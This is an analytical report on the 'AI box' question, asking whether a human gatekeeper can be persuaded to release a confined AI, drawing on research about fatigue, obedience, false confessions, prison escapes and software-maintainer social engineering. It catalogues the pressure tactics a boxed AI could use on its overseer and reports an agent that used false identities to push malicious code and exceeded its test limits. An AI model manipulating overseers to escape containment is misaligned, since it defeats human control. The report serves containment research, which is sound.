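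A witness to a test of the claim therefore can't just ask the gatekeeper whether he feels rested. A record of the previous night's sleep isn't enough either, because someone who slept eight hours after two weeks of short nights may not have fully recovered. One or two weeks of sleep records, perhaps from a wrist monitor, and a short reaction-time test before the session would catch more of these cases. Repeating the reaction-time test afterwards would show how far he had declined by the time he decided. Since he may be unable to judge his own decline during the game, it would be safer to fix the finishing time beforehand.

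### Alcohol, drugs and coffee

Research doesn't clearly show that alcohol would make a gatekeeper easier to persuade. In *The Effects of Alcohol on Interrogative Suggestibility*, Santtila, Ekholm and Niemi (1999) gave volunteers different amounts of alcohol, then tested their suggestibility on the Gudjonsson scale. The intoxicated volunteers were less suggestible than the sober ones. Van Oorsouw, Merckelbach and Smeets (2015) found the opposite in *Alcohol Intoxication Impairs Memory and Increases Suggestibility for a Mock Crime*. They recruited drinkers in bars, had them act out a minor crime, and questioned them about it. The drunk participants remembered less and went along more with misleading questions.

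The methods differ enough to explain some of this conflict. Santtila and colleagues decided who drank and how much, so their groups should otherwise have been similar. Drinkers in a bar choose for themselves, and heavy drinkers may differ from light drinkers in other ways. But people in bars can get much drunker than researchers would usually allow in a laboratory. Alcohol may also have two opposing effects on scores. It could make people care less about a questioner's disapproval, which would lower their scores, and it could leave gaps in their memory for the questioner to fill, which would raise them.

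Both studies measured suggestibility, and together their results don't suggest that either release or refusal is more likely. If the disapproval explanation is right, a mildly drunk gatekeeper might find it easier to be rude to the AI. He might also forget why he was being rude, or treat the exercise as a joke. Requiring sobriety still makes sense, because otherwise both sides would argue about how alcohol had affected the result.

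Police officers and intelligence services spent decades looking for a "truth drug" that would remove a person's resistance, mostly among sedatives such as sodium amytal. In *Narcoanalysis and Truth*, Redlich, Ravitz and Dession (1951) asked volunteers to reveal something embarrassing, gave them a cover story to protect it, and questioned them under sodium amytal. Some volunteers kept to the cover story. Bimmerle (1961) reviewed the evidence for the CIA's in-house journal in *"Truth" Drugs in Interrogation* and concluded that no drug reliably makes people tell the truth. Sedated people talk more, but they can still hold things back and may mix fact with fantasy.

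Revealing a secret is the outcome closest to compliance. Some volunteers gave way, but others protected a cover story while heavily sedated, so they kept to a simple resolution in a state much worse than ordinary tiredness. The drugs' poor record at extracting secrets is therefore mild evidence that a gatekeeper who relies on a rule can resist persuasion, though it doesn't show that a sedated person could guard an AI safely.

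LSD has a clearer effect on suggestibility, though of another kind. In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers* (2015), Carhart-Harris and colleagues tested ten people on the drug and on a placebo. They read out suggestions to imagine various sensations, which the volunteers rated as feeling more real on LSD. Imagining something vividly is different from believing a false detail, and even more different from agreeing to a request, so the experiment supports neither answer to this report's question. At most it gives some reason to worry about a gatekeeper on LSD if the AI relies on vivid stories about its own suffering or the future it could bring.

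Caffeine is the drug a gatekeeper is most likely to have taken, and it complicates the idea that an alert person is harder to persuade. In *Caffeine, Cognition, and Persuasion*, Martin and colleagues (2005) gave people caffeine or a placebo before they read a persuasive message. Those given caffeine agreed with it more. The researchers concluded that caffeine had led people to process the arguments more thoroughly, which fits the earlier finding that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive. This result favours release when the AI has a good case. A gatekeeper who drinks coffee to get through a long session may remember his rule better, but he will also follow the AI's reasoning more closely.

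## Coercion and pressure

Unlike fatigue or alcohol, a threat can lead a gatekeeper to release the AI without impairing his judgment. If someone credibly threatens to kill his family unless he opens the box, he can still believe that release is dangerous, weigh one harm sensibly against the other, and open it anyway. The claim therefore requires that he be under no threat, as well as rested and sober.

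People also give in to authority, nagging and guilt without being threatened. Someone who says he can't be talked into releasing the AI has to decide whether giving in to that kind of pressure would prove him wrong.

### What counts as a threat

Most modern philosophical work on coercion starts from an account that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Applied to the box, they say that an AI coerces a gatekeeper if:

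1. The AI aims to stop him from choosing to keep it in.
2. It tells him that if he keeps it in, it will bring about something that makes keeping it in less attractive to him.
3. He finds this credible.
4. He doesn't keep it in.
5. Part of his reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The second condition separates threats from warnings. An AI might say that an epidemic will kill thousands unless the gatekeeper lets the AI out to help. This is a warning, because the AI isn't saying that it will cause the epidemic. It is giving the gatekeeper a reason, perhaps a false one, and if he acts on it, the AI has persuaded him.

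The fifth condition excludes some cases in which the AI makes threats. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over his money because he pities the robber. Most theorists would say the robber has not coerced him. By the same reasoning, the AI has not coerced a gatekeeper who ignores its threats but lets it out because he feels sorry for it.

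A real threat doesn't always excuse giving in. In Alan Wertheimer's theory, a threat coerces someone only if it leaves him no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener illustrates this with a person who may be entitled to damage a car to save his arm, but not to kill someone to save his flowers. A gatekeeper who releases a possibly catastrophic AI to avoid an embarrassing disclosure is closer to the second case.

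Offers are harder to classify. Most theorists say offers don't coerce, because someone who refuses an offer is no worse off than before. But Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. An AI that will hand over a cure only after its release raises the same difficulty. Joel Feinberg argued that an offer can coerce when refusing it would be unbearable, as when a millionaire will pay to save a poor woman's child only if she has sex with him. By that standard, an AI with a cure could coerce a gatekeeper whose child is dying. Anyone who wants to count such offers as coercion should say so before the conversation starts.

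*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) objects to the whole line of thought that Nozick began. Anderson calls it the "pressure" approach because it focuses on how threats press on the victim's will. In Kiener's summary of Anderson's own account, a coercer uses a large advantage in power to limit what someone else can do. On this account, a sealed-in AI is an unlikely coercer, because the gatekeeper holds nearly all the power. The AI could only threaten what it will do if someone else lets it out, or what its allies outside will do now.

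Neither account settles how to classify authority, urgency, repetition, isolation and guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling from coercion by stipulation, while Kiener reports an ongoing debate about whether social and moral pressure can coerce someone deciding whether to donate a kidney to a relative. The narrow meaning of coercion suits the claim about gatekeepers better, because guilt, like discomfort, is an ordinary part of persuasion.

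### Obedience without a threat

The best-known evidence that people give in without being threatened is Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and was told to give him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an accountant working for Milgram. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then went silent.

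If a participant hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four scripted replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If he still refused, the session ended. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts.

This was not coercion by Nozick's conditions. The last reply mentions no consequence, though it sounds like a threat. The experimenter couldn't punish anyone, and he had told the men that their $4.50 was theirs whatever happened. He also hadn't persuaded them that they were doing right. Many sweated, trembled and condemned what they were doing while they carried on. So a gatekeeper's belief that release is wrong may not stop him from releasing the AI.

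Milgram also asked 14 psychology students to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average they expected about one to reach 450 volts, and no student expected more than three. Milgram conceded that a written description may not have conveyed the situation. But people who watched through one-way mirrors, and knew every detail, also underestimated how far participants would go. Both groups were predicting what strangers would do, while the students who wrongly imagined that they would refuse to hand over their phones were predicting their own behavior.

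According to Scientific American, the 65% figure comes from one baseline experiment, and Milgram's 1974 book describes 18 variants. The figure is therefore not a general rate of obedience. In a pilot study where the learner gave no feedback, almost everyone went to 450 volts. When participants sat in the same room as the learner, 40% did. Sympathy for someone nearby apparently helped people defy the experimenter. In an AI box, the AI pleads with the gatekeeper, while the people its release might harm are far away and silent, so the same sympathy would make release more likely.

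Some of Milgram's participants may also have obeyed because they trusted Yale. The experimenter told them that the shocks were painful but caused no lasting damage, and they had reason to believe him because the study was run at a respected university. To that extent, they were judging the evidence, though wrongly, as well as yielding to pressure.

Ethics boards later made close repeats of the experiment very difficult. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) reports a version with 70 adults that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protests aloud in one of Milgram's later versions. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79% continued to the end, so Burger could estimate what his own participants would have done. He found obedience only slightly lower than Milgram had 45 years earlier, and seeing another person refuse did not significantly reduce it.

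Elms (2009), a research assistant on the original project, asked how far the study had replicated Milgram's. His question is fair, because the estimate assumes that modern participants who pass 150 volts would behave like those of the 1960s. The study is better evidence that people still continue after a first protest than that most would still continue to the final shock.

In most realistic cases, authority would help to keep the AI in. Milgram's experimenter represented the institution that had set up the task, whereas a gatekeeper's employer has told him to keep the box shut. An obedient gatekeeper should therefore be harder to persuade, unless the AI can convince him that his employer has changed the instruction. Milgram's other explanations for obedience apply more directly. He thought his participants felt obliged to help, had little time to reflect, and could not talk to anyone else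 about what the experimenter was entitled to ask. A gatekeeper who has fixed his rule in advance has already reflected, but he may still feel obliged to be fair to the AI, and he too may have no one to consult.

### Signing a false confession

Interrogation is closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because one person spends the whole conversation trying to get another to do something he initially refuses to do. *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) describes a small laboratory version. Students did a reaction-time task at a fast or slow pace, and the researchers then falsely accused them of damaging the computer by pressing a forbidden key. All the students at first denied it. An accomplice then said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she hadn't.

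*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on false confessions, reports that 48% of participants signed a confession after only an accusation and a request. The false witness raised that share to 94%. Some of those who signed also came to believe that they had done it.

This jump is unusually large. It multiplied the odds of signing by about 17. A 2023 meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite found that false evidence multiplies the odds of a false confession by about 2.9, compared with direct questioning. An effect of that size would raise a signing rate of 48% to about 73%.

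The students could be unsure whether they had hit the key, as in the sleep-loss study, which used the same set-up. Russano and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by accusing people of something they could hardly have done by accident. An accomplice got some participants to break the experiment's rules by helping with a problem. The experimenter later accused both guilty and innocent participants of cheating and asked them to sign a confession. He promised leniency to one group, played down the seriousness of the alleged cheating to a second, did both with a third, and did neither with a fourth.

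Guilty participants confessed more often than innocent ones, and both tactics led to more confessions. But playing down the offence increased false confessions more than true ones, so a confession became weaker evidence of guilt.

A gatekeeper is more like the innocent participants in Russano's experiment than the guilty ones, because he too starts out knowing that he shouldn't do what the other person wants. Some of the innocent participants signed a statement they knew to be false after someone made it seem less serious. An AI could likewise make release seem like a small step. In the 2023 meta-analysis, playing down the offence multiplied the odds of giving in by about 2.6 under direct questioning. At that rate, a 2% chance of giving in would rise to about 5%, so most gatekeepers who started at 2% would still refuse. Kassin and colleagues also cite evidence that the tactic works particularly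 well after the interviewer has built up a rapport, and a box game leaves plenty of time for that.

In a review accepted for publication in 2024, Welner and others object that most experiments of this kind use students or volunteers in staged exercises, without the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. The review appears on the website of a firm that trains interrogators and so has an interest in the dispute, but the objection is reasonable. Real suspects face much more pressure than students and lose much more by confessing. A real gatekeeper would have even more reason to refuse, so the percentages from these experiments are poor estimates of how often he would give in.

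In an experiment by Kassin and Norwick (2004), 81% of innocent participants questioned about a mock crime waived their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty participants. Most of the innocent explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. They were right, but that belief led them to give up a protection they might have needed. A gatekeeper who is sure that he will never release the AI has a similar reason not to bother ending the conversation when he can.

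### What the interrogation records can show

False confessions show that people sometimes give in to pressure even when doing so harms them severely. Kassin and colleagues distinguish compliant confessors, who know they are innocent but want the interrogation to stop, from those who come to believe they may be guilty. Peter Reilly, who was 18 when he found his mother dying in 1973, belonged to the second group. After hours of questioning and being told that he had failed a supposedly infallible lie-detector test, he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He later described a false memory of killing her.

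Steven Drizin and Richard Leo (2004) collected 125 proven false confessions in the United States from 1971 to 2002. Interrogation times were available for 47 of them and averaged 16.3 hours, including any breaks. About a third of these interrogations lasted 6 to 12 hours, and 39% lasted 12 to 24. Most ordinary interrogations in the United States and Britain last between half an hour and two hours.

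Interrogations run long partly because suspects resist, so the contrast may overstate how dangerous long interrogations are. A guilty suspect who confesses after an hour ends the session, while an innocent one who keeps denying the crime may prolong it. We also don't know how long the other 78 interrogations lasted. AI box games have a similar problem, since an AI player who hasn't persuaded the gatekeeper has a reason to continue for as long as the gatekeeper will stay.

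Newer collections are larger, but they cover people who were wrongly convicted, whether or not they had confessed. Kassin and colleagues report these figures, current to 2024:

| Collection | Exonerations | Share involving a false confession | Share in homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Registry of Exonerations (US) | Over 3,600 | 13% | 23% |
| Innocence Project (US, DNA cases) | – | Nearly 30% | 61% |
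| European Registry of Exonerations | 136 | 37% | 52% |

The Innocence Project also counts cases in which a co-defendant's false confession implicated the innocent person, which partly explains its higher figures.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an innocent person confesses under questioning. Drizin and Leo's cases are all confessions, so they leave out every innocent suspect who didn't confess. The registries include some people who never confessed, but only if a court convicted them, and a confession makes conviction much more likely.

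Suppose police question 10,000 innocent people and 1% confess. If courts convict 80% of those who confess and 5% of the rest, they will wrongly convict 80 people who confessed and 495 who didn't, so about 14% of the wrongly convicted will have confessed. Now suppose that 3% confess and courts convict 15% of those who don't. The share is again about 14%, although people confess three times as often. These figures are invented and ignore the many wrongful convictions that never come to light. The registries also omit many false confessions because police dropped the charges before trial or nobody proved the confessor innocent.

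The cases also mix several causes. A 16-hour interrogation often runs into the night, so a suspect is likely to be short of sleep as well as alone and under accusation. Some suspects have falsely confessed so that they would be allowed to sleep. We can't know from the records how many of the suspects who falsely confessed would have held out after a night's rest.

Many confessors were vulnerable in other ways. Of 34 British wrongful convictions that rested mainly on confessions, 24 primarily involved a suspect's mental vulnerability. Many of the best-known American confessors were teenagers. Police custody is also a form of physical coercion, and some scholars argue that confinement can make people feel unable to refuse anything. These cases therefore don't refute a claim about rested adults who are under no threat, but they do undermine the idea that disastrous personal consequences are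 enough to stop someone from giving in.

### Pressure through a text terminal

An AI confined to a text channel can't lock the gatekeeper in a room or keep him awake by force. The table compares the AI's options with what the usual rules of the AI box game allow.

| Pressure | Confined AI with a text channel | Usual rules of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Impossible | Excluded |
| Threats | Possible if the gatekeeper believes them | Only within the story |
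| Authority | Difficult, since his employer wants the AI kept in | Only within the story |
| Urgency | Possible | Only within the story |
| Repetition | Possible while he keeps reading | Allowed, and he can't leave for two hours |
| Isolation | Depends on who else he can talk to | Required, since he can't consult real friends |
| Guilt | Possible | Allowed |
| False evidence | Possible where he can't check | The AI player usually decides test results |
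| Lack of sleep | Possible if sessions run long or late | No rule |

Guilt and repetition keep more of their force in the game than other kinds of pressure do. An emergency in the story can't hurt anyone, and a gatekeeper can drop out of character to remind himself of this. But any guilt he feels about being unfair to the other player is real, and so is his irritation at hearing the same request for the twentieth time. The game therefore tests resistance to guilt and nagging better than resistance to urgency.

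A suspect can doubt a detective who falsely claims to have found his fingerprints, but a gatekeeper usually can't dispute the AI player's test results. This matters little if the gatekeeper simply refuses to release the AI, but it could make him very vulnerable to persuasion if he has promised himself to follow the evidence.

The game also leaves out pressure from a crowd. A persuader on the open internet could pose as several people with the same complaint. This may have happened to a software maintainer whom strangers pressed to share control of his project. A properly confined AI can't create this kind of pressure unless it can recruit people outside.

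A gatekeeper in the AI-box game is less isolated than a suspect in a police station, and only for as long as the game lasts. In England and Wales, the police must normally give a detained suspect eight hours of continuous rest in any 24, and a vulnerable suspect should have another adult present during questioning. An organisation guarding a real AI could easily give its gatekeepers the same rest and have a second person present when they talk to the AI.

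## People who guarded something real

A gatekeeper in an AI box game knows that nothing terrible will happen if he gives in. Prison staff and maintainers of widely used software don't have that reassurance, and people sometimes try to talk them into handing over what they guard. Their experience shows how people behave when giving in has real consequences.

### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

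Some people who doubt that a human could talk his way out of the box point to prisons. A commenter under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* suggested that prisoners and staff already play the game a million times a day, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* imagines Yudkowsky in prison and calls it very unlikely that he could persuade a guard to free him within a few hours.

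Official figures support them. HMPPS (2026), the agency that runs prisons in England and Wales, counted 14 escapes in the year to March 2026. All 14 prisoners got away from staff escorting them, and none broke out of a prison. No year since 2004–05 has had more than four escapes from prisons. Private contractors made 589,420 escorted journeys and lost 11 prisoners, about one per 54,000 journeys.

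These counts should include any prisoner known to have talked his way out. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) classes a release as an escape when the prisoner caused it by manipulation, for example by impersonating someone else. HMPPS separately counted 192 releases in error, for reasons such as a lost warrant or a miscalculated sentence. A few of these could be undetected deceptions, but freeing the wrong man by mistake would not count as release in the sense used here.

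Figures for the United States are poorer because there is no central federal database, according to KGUN 9's *How common are prison escapes in the US*. Jeff Mellow, who co-wrote a study of 503 American escape incidents from 2009, called it "super rare" for staff to help, as quoted in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *An Alabama Correctional Officer Helped a Murder Suspect Escape* (2022). In Canada, most escapes from federal custody between 2017 and 2021 were unplanned and non-violent, according to the Government of Canada's *Escapes from federal custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (2023). They generally happened at minimum-security sites, where a prisoner probably has less need to win over a guard.

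Someone who replied to the commenter on the 2024 game thought escapes were more common than this, and mentioned Danelo Cavalcante, who broke out of a Pennsylvania jail in 2023, and hospital patients who had escaped from their escorts. Neither example seems to have involved persuading a guard, so they don't weaken the comparison.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how often prisoners try to talk an officer into freeing them. Most of those million daily conversations are about meals, work and visits. If 1,000 prisoners a year seriously tried and all failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.3%. If only 20 tried and all failed, it could be as high as 14%. Prisoners may seldom try because they have little to offer a guard who would face punishment, and because, as another commenter pointed out, an escaped prisoner has to spend the rest of his life in hiding.

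A prison officer also differs from the gatekeeper because he usually can't free anyone alone. A prisoner would still have to get past other locked doors, other officers and regular head counts. A prisoner with a good case for going out can also take it to officials who have the authority to agree. HMPPS recorded 404,005 temporary releases in the year to March 2026, and only 51 ended with a prisoner failing to return. The officer can therefore easily answer any argument by saying that the decision isn't his. A gatekeeper could say the same only if he left the decision to outside inspectors.

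### The escape from Clinton

In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the prison tailor shop where they worked, had helped them. She gave them hacksaw blades, had sexual contact with Matt and gave Sweat nude photographs of herself, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. She said they had enticed her into a fantasy of helping them escape. A guard, Gene Palmer, brought them frozen meat from Mitchell with tools hidden inside.

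Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's inspector general, published a 150-page report on the escape a year later. It drew on more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat and Mitchell, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*. The report described the escapees as "two particularly cunning and resourceful inmates", according to WTSP, a television station. Leahy Scott called Mitchell's conduct wilful and criminal, but the guard's reckless.

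Mitchell's case is the best real-world evidence against a gatekeeper's confidence. She knew the men wanted to escape, and she had a job, a husband who worked in the same prison, and her liberty to lose. A court later sentenced her to two years and four months to seven years in prison. The men who persuaded her were not exceptionally intelligent by the standards of this debate. Defenders of the claim are right that a player in a game has little reason to refuse, but Mitchell had strong reasons to refuse and still helped the men.

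She agreed to do less than open a gate, though. The men cut their own way out, which they could do because much else at Clinton had failed. Officers at the entrance did not search staff bags, which let Mitchell bring in tools, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). Sweat worked in the tunnels under the prison for 85 days, and more than 400 head counts in that time failed to show that he was missing. Officials had been looking into his relationship with Mitchell since at least February but had not interviewed the relevant witnesses.

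Mitchell also stopped before the end. She had agreed to meet the men outside with a car, a gun and camping gear, but she never came. Under the plan, Matt would then have killed her husband, and she and the men would have driven to Mexico. Months of attention had persuaded her to commit serious crimes, but not to take the last step. This is not very reassuring about the box, even if it could suggest that people have a limit that talk won't shift, because the prisoners were already out by the time she reached hers. A confined AI might likewise need only a few smaller concessions, none of which feels to the gatekeeper like letting it go.

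Palmer's part in the escape counts against the suggestion in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* that prison guards might make good gatekeepers. If he was reckless rather than complicit, he probably never changed his mind about whether murderers should go free. He did a favour for people he knew, and firm beliefs don't protect someone against a request that doesn't seem to conflict with them.

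The scandal did not make everyone at Clinton more careful, either. BTPM (2018), a public radio station, reported that another civilian worker there had an improper relationship with an inmate in 2017. She almost certainly knew what had happened to Mitchell.

### Two attempts on software maintainers

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid volunteer. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. The following spring, other correspondents complained on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow, and said there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer.

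Collin answered in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited how much he could care for the project, and reminded the list that it was a hobby. One of the complainants said he was sorry, but urged Collin to recognise his limits and pass some of the work to someone else. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan published his first release of the software in March 2023. His February 2024 release contained a hidden back door, which Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed almost by accident and made public the next month.

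Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The people who complained left almost no other trace online, so many observers suspect that they were invented to put pressure on Collin. If so, he probably had no idea that what looked like a small group of dissatisfied users was working with Jia Tan, who was offering to help.

Collin may have given up control because he was unwell and worn down. In experiments on sleep loss, tired people complied more readily, but none of those experiments studied long illness or months of criticism. A healthy maintainer might have made the same decision, since Collin had too much to do and a capable person who had worked reliably for months was willing to share the work. Trusting Jia Tan was reasonable on the evidence Collin had, but much of that evidence was meant to deceive him.

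That makes the case a poor counterexample to the gatekeeper's claim. Collin knowingly shared control, but he didn't know what he was letting in, whereas a gatekeeper knows from the first message. He also couldn't have protected himself by refusing all help, because a maintainer who does that will eventually have to abandon the project. His experience is more relevant to a gatekeeper who has promised to release the AI if the evidence is good enough.

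In July 2026 an AI agent made a much quicker attempt on another maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had given the agent a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. The agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

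### Time, trust and warning

The three cases differ in almost every respect that matters to the claim.

| | Clinton | XZ Utils | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Two prisoners | A contributor, and complainants who may have been his inventions | An AI agent with false identities |
| Duration | At least four months | Nearly 17 months until the contributor published a version | Four days at most |
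| Stakes for the guardian | Her job and liberty | His reputation and his users' security | Reputation and users' security |
| Guardian's state | Emotionally involved with the prisoners | Poor health, little time | Unknown |
| Aware of the attempt? | Knew that they planned to escape | Apparently not | Recognised the code as malicious |
| Outcome | Supplied tools, then withdrew | Shared control | Refused |

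Both persuaders who succeeded took months, while the one that failed had only days. This fits the idea that persuasion depends on building a relationship, which takes time. But three cases are too few to establish that, and the successful attempts may have lasted longer because the persuaders were making progress and so had reason to continue. The two long cases also don't contradict someone who claims only that he could hold out for an evening.

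Being warned and having code to inspect both seem to have helped the maintainer in the AISI incident. The agent invented supporters, but they couldn't change what the code did, and a reader with the right skills could check it. A gatekeeper talking to an AI through a terminal usually has only the AI's word to go on. AISI was only partly reassured by the outcome, noting that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

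The refusal is also weak evidence about how well people resist a determined human. The agent was trying to solve a technical challenge, and pressing the maintainer was only one of the approaches it tried. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the whole thing was fictional. Nobody has shown whether the agent was more or less persuasive in that setting than a skilled person.

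Mitchell's position was closer to a gatekeeper's, since she knew what the prisoners wanted and that she must not help them. But their influence came from months of personal contact at work, including sexual contact, and most of that is impossible through a text terminal. Fear may also have played a part, since the prisoners were murderers.

### Attempts that nobody records

Collecting famous cases will make guardians look weaker than they are, because an escape or a back door brings investigators and reporters, while a refusal leaves little record. A prison officer who turns down a suspicious request may mention it to a colleague and then forget it. A software maintainer who ignores a pushy stranger leaves behind an unanswered email. Refusals like these go unrecorded even more easily than uneventful wins by gatekeepers in the AI box game.

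But counting only escapes understates how often prisoners persuade staff, because it misses staff who gave in to smaller requests, and those cases can stay hidden. Investigators found widespread smuggling by staff at Clinton only after an escape brought them there. If Matt and Sweat had wanted only drugs and phones, their hold over Mitchell might never have become public. HMPPS counted 11,916 finds of mobile phones in English and Welsh prisons in the year to March 2026, but its totals don't show how many came in through staff whom a prisoner had won over.

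AISI has an unusually complete record because it could examine what the persuaders did, including when they failed. It reviewed all 122 runs of its test and found that agents had acted outside its limits in 10 of them. Most of those actions weren't attempts to persuade anyone, so the figures don't show how often maintainers yield. But reviewing every run is the right method, because it doesn't rely on the guardian to report each attempt. Prisons could partly do the same by logging every time staff report that a prisoner has asked for a forbidden favour.

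Even a complete log would leave out much of what the claim requires. No witness checked whether Mitchell, Collin or the other maintainer was rested and sober, and Collin had said publicly that he was unwell. Mitchell couldn't free anyone by herself, and the two maintainers were supposed to accept good contributions, not refuse everything. None of the three is publicly known to have estimated beforehand how likely they were to give in, so their cases can't show whether people who feel certain they would refuse are right.

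## Stating the belief as betting odds

Someone who says that nobody could talk him into releasing an AI might think his chance of giving in is 5%, or one in a million. Evidence that refutes the one-in-a-million estimate may be compatible with 5%, so he needs to say which he believes. Asking for betting odds is a natural way to find out, and several people who make the claim have already offered to bet on it.

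### How a bet measures a belief

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed a theory that treats probability as one person's degree of belief. The philosopher Donald Gillies (2000) explains in *The subjective theory* how they proposed to measure it. Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be the extent to which someone will act on it. To measure this, he proposed offering the person a bet and finding the lowest odds they would accept. He had considered using the feeling of conviction that accompanies a belief, but rejected it because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. In Gillies's example, a man eats a slice of bread without hesitation, yet has no strong feeling that it will nourish rather than poison him.

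In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks a man to choose a number *q* between 0 and 1 for some event. She then chooses a stake *S*. He pays her *q* × *S*, and she pays him *S* if the event happens. She may choose a negative stake, in which case she pays him at the start and he pays her if the event happens.

He has to choose *q* before he knows which side of the bet he will take. He would name a low number if he knew he would be betting on the event, to get the bet cheaply, and a high number if he knew he would be betting against it. Since he doesn't know which it will be, his safest choice is the probability he believes.

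*On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* notes that people commonly read de Finetti as defining belief by betting behaviour. On that reading, a gatekeeper's degree of belief is the same thing as his readiness to bet. It seems better to treat the bet as a measurement of his belief, because a measurement can be wrong, and is especially likely to be when people bet on their own behaviour.

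### What the 2024 offer reveals

A reader commenting on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* offered to play the gatekeeper against anyone at 10 to 1, with a referee from the LessWrong community whom both players accepted. The smallest bet was his $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, and the largest was $100,000 against $10,000.

These odds break even at a 1 in 11 chance of release (about 9.1%). If he wants to make money, his offer shows that he puts the chance below that, but not how far below. If the chance that he releases the AI is *p*, he gains 1,000 − 11,000*p* dollars on average from the smallest bet. That is $10 at 9% and almost $1,000 at one in a million, so he could sensibly make the same offer in either case.

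Longer odds would reveal more:

| Odds the gatekeeper offers | Break-even chance of release | His stake against $1,000 | AI player's stake against $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1 in 11 (9.1%) | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 to 1 | 1 in 101 (0.99%) | $100,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 in 1,001 (0.1%) | $1 million | $10 |

The man who made the offer wrote that no currently available intelligence could get him to release the AI, which suggests he put the chance of that far below 9%. He could have shown this by keeping his own stake at $10,000 and asking opponents to stake only $100. That would also have attracted more opponents, since anyone who thought they had more than a 1% chance of winning would expect to profit.

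But we can't conclude that he thought the risk was close to 9%. He chose which side of the bet to take, so he had no reason to offer better odds than he needed to. Gillies's psychologist prevents this by keeping the direction of the bet secret.

An accepted bet is more informative, because we can also infer something about what the other side believes. In August 2026 five people bet on whether US real GDP per capita would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), those who expected such growth staked $60,000 against $240,000. The bet breaks even at a 20% chance, so they presumably think the chance is higher than that and the other side thinks it is lower.

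### Why a forecast of zero costs so much

No finite odds express a belief of exactly 0%. A gatekeeper who held it should be willing to risk everything he owns to win a cent, and few people who say "zero" would do that.

Forecasters can also score stated probabilities without betting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *x* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. A gatekeeper who forecasts a 1% chance of release, and so a 99% chance of refusal, incurs a penalty of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, if he refuses, and −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, if he releases the AI.

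| Forecast chance of release | Penalty if he refuses | Penalty if he releases the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | Unlimited |

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, lowering a forecast from 0.1% to zero improves the score by about 0.001 if the gatekeeper refuses, but worsens it without limit if he releases the AI. Tarwedge forecast a 0% chance that he would open the box and then opened it, so no number of correct later forecasts could repair his average score.

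The score rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose a gatekeeper believes his chance of giving in is 1%. If he says so, his expected penalty is 0.056. Claiming 0.1% to sound tougher raises it to 0.070, and claiming 5% to seem modest raises it to 0.081.

The logarithmic score's unlimited penalty may seem unfair to someone who said "zero" when he meant "too small to bother with". Scoring the square of the error would be gentler, but it hardly distinguishes between confident forecasts. After a release, a forecast of 1% would get a penalty of 0.98, and a forecast of 0% would get 1. The logarithmic score suits this claim better because the difference between unlikely and impossible matters a great deal to it. A gatekeeper who doesn't want to risk an unlimited penalty can say 0.1% instead of zero.

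### How often certain people are wrong

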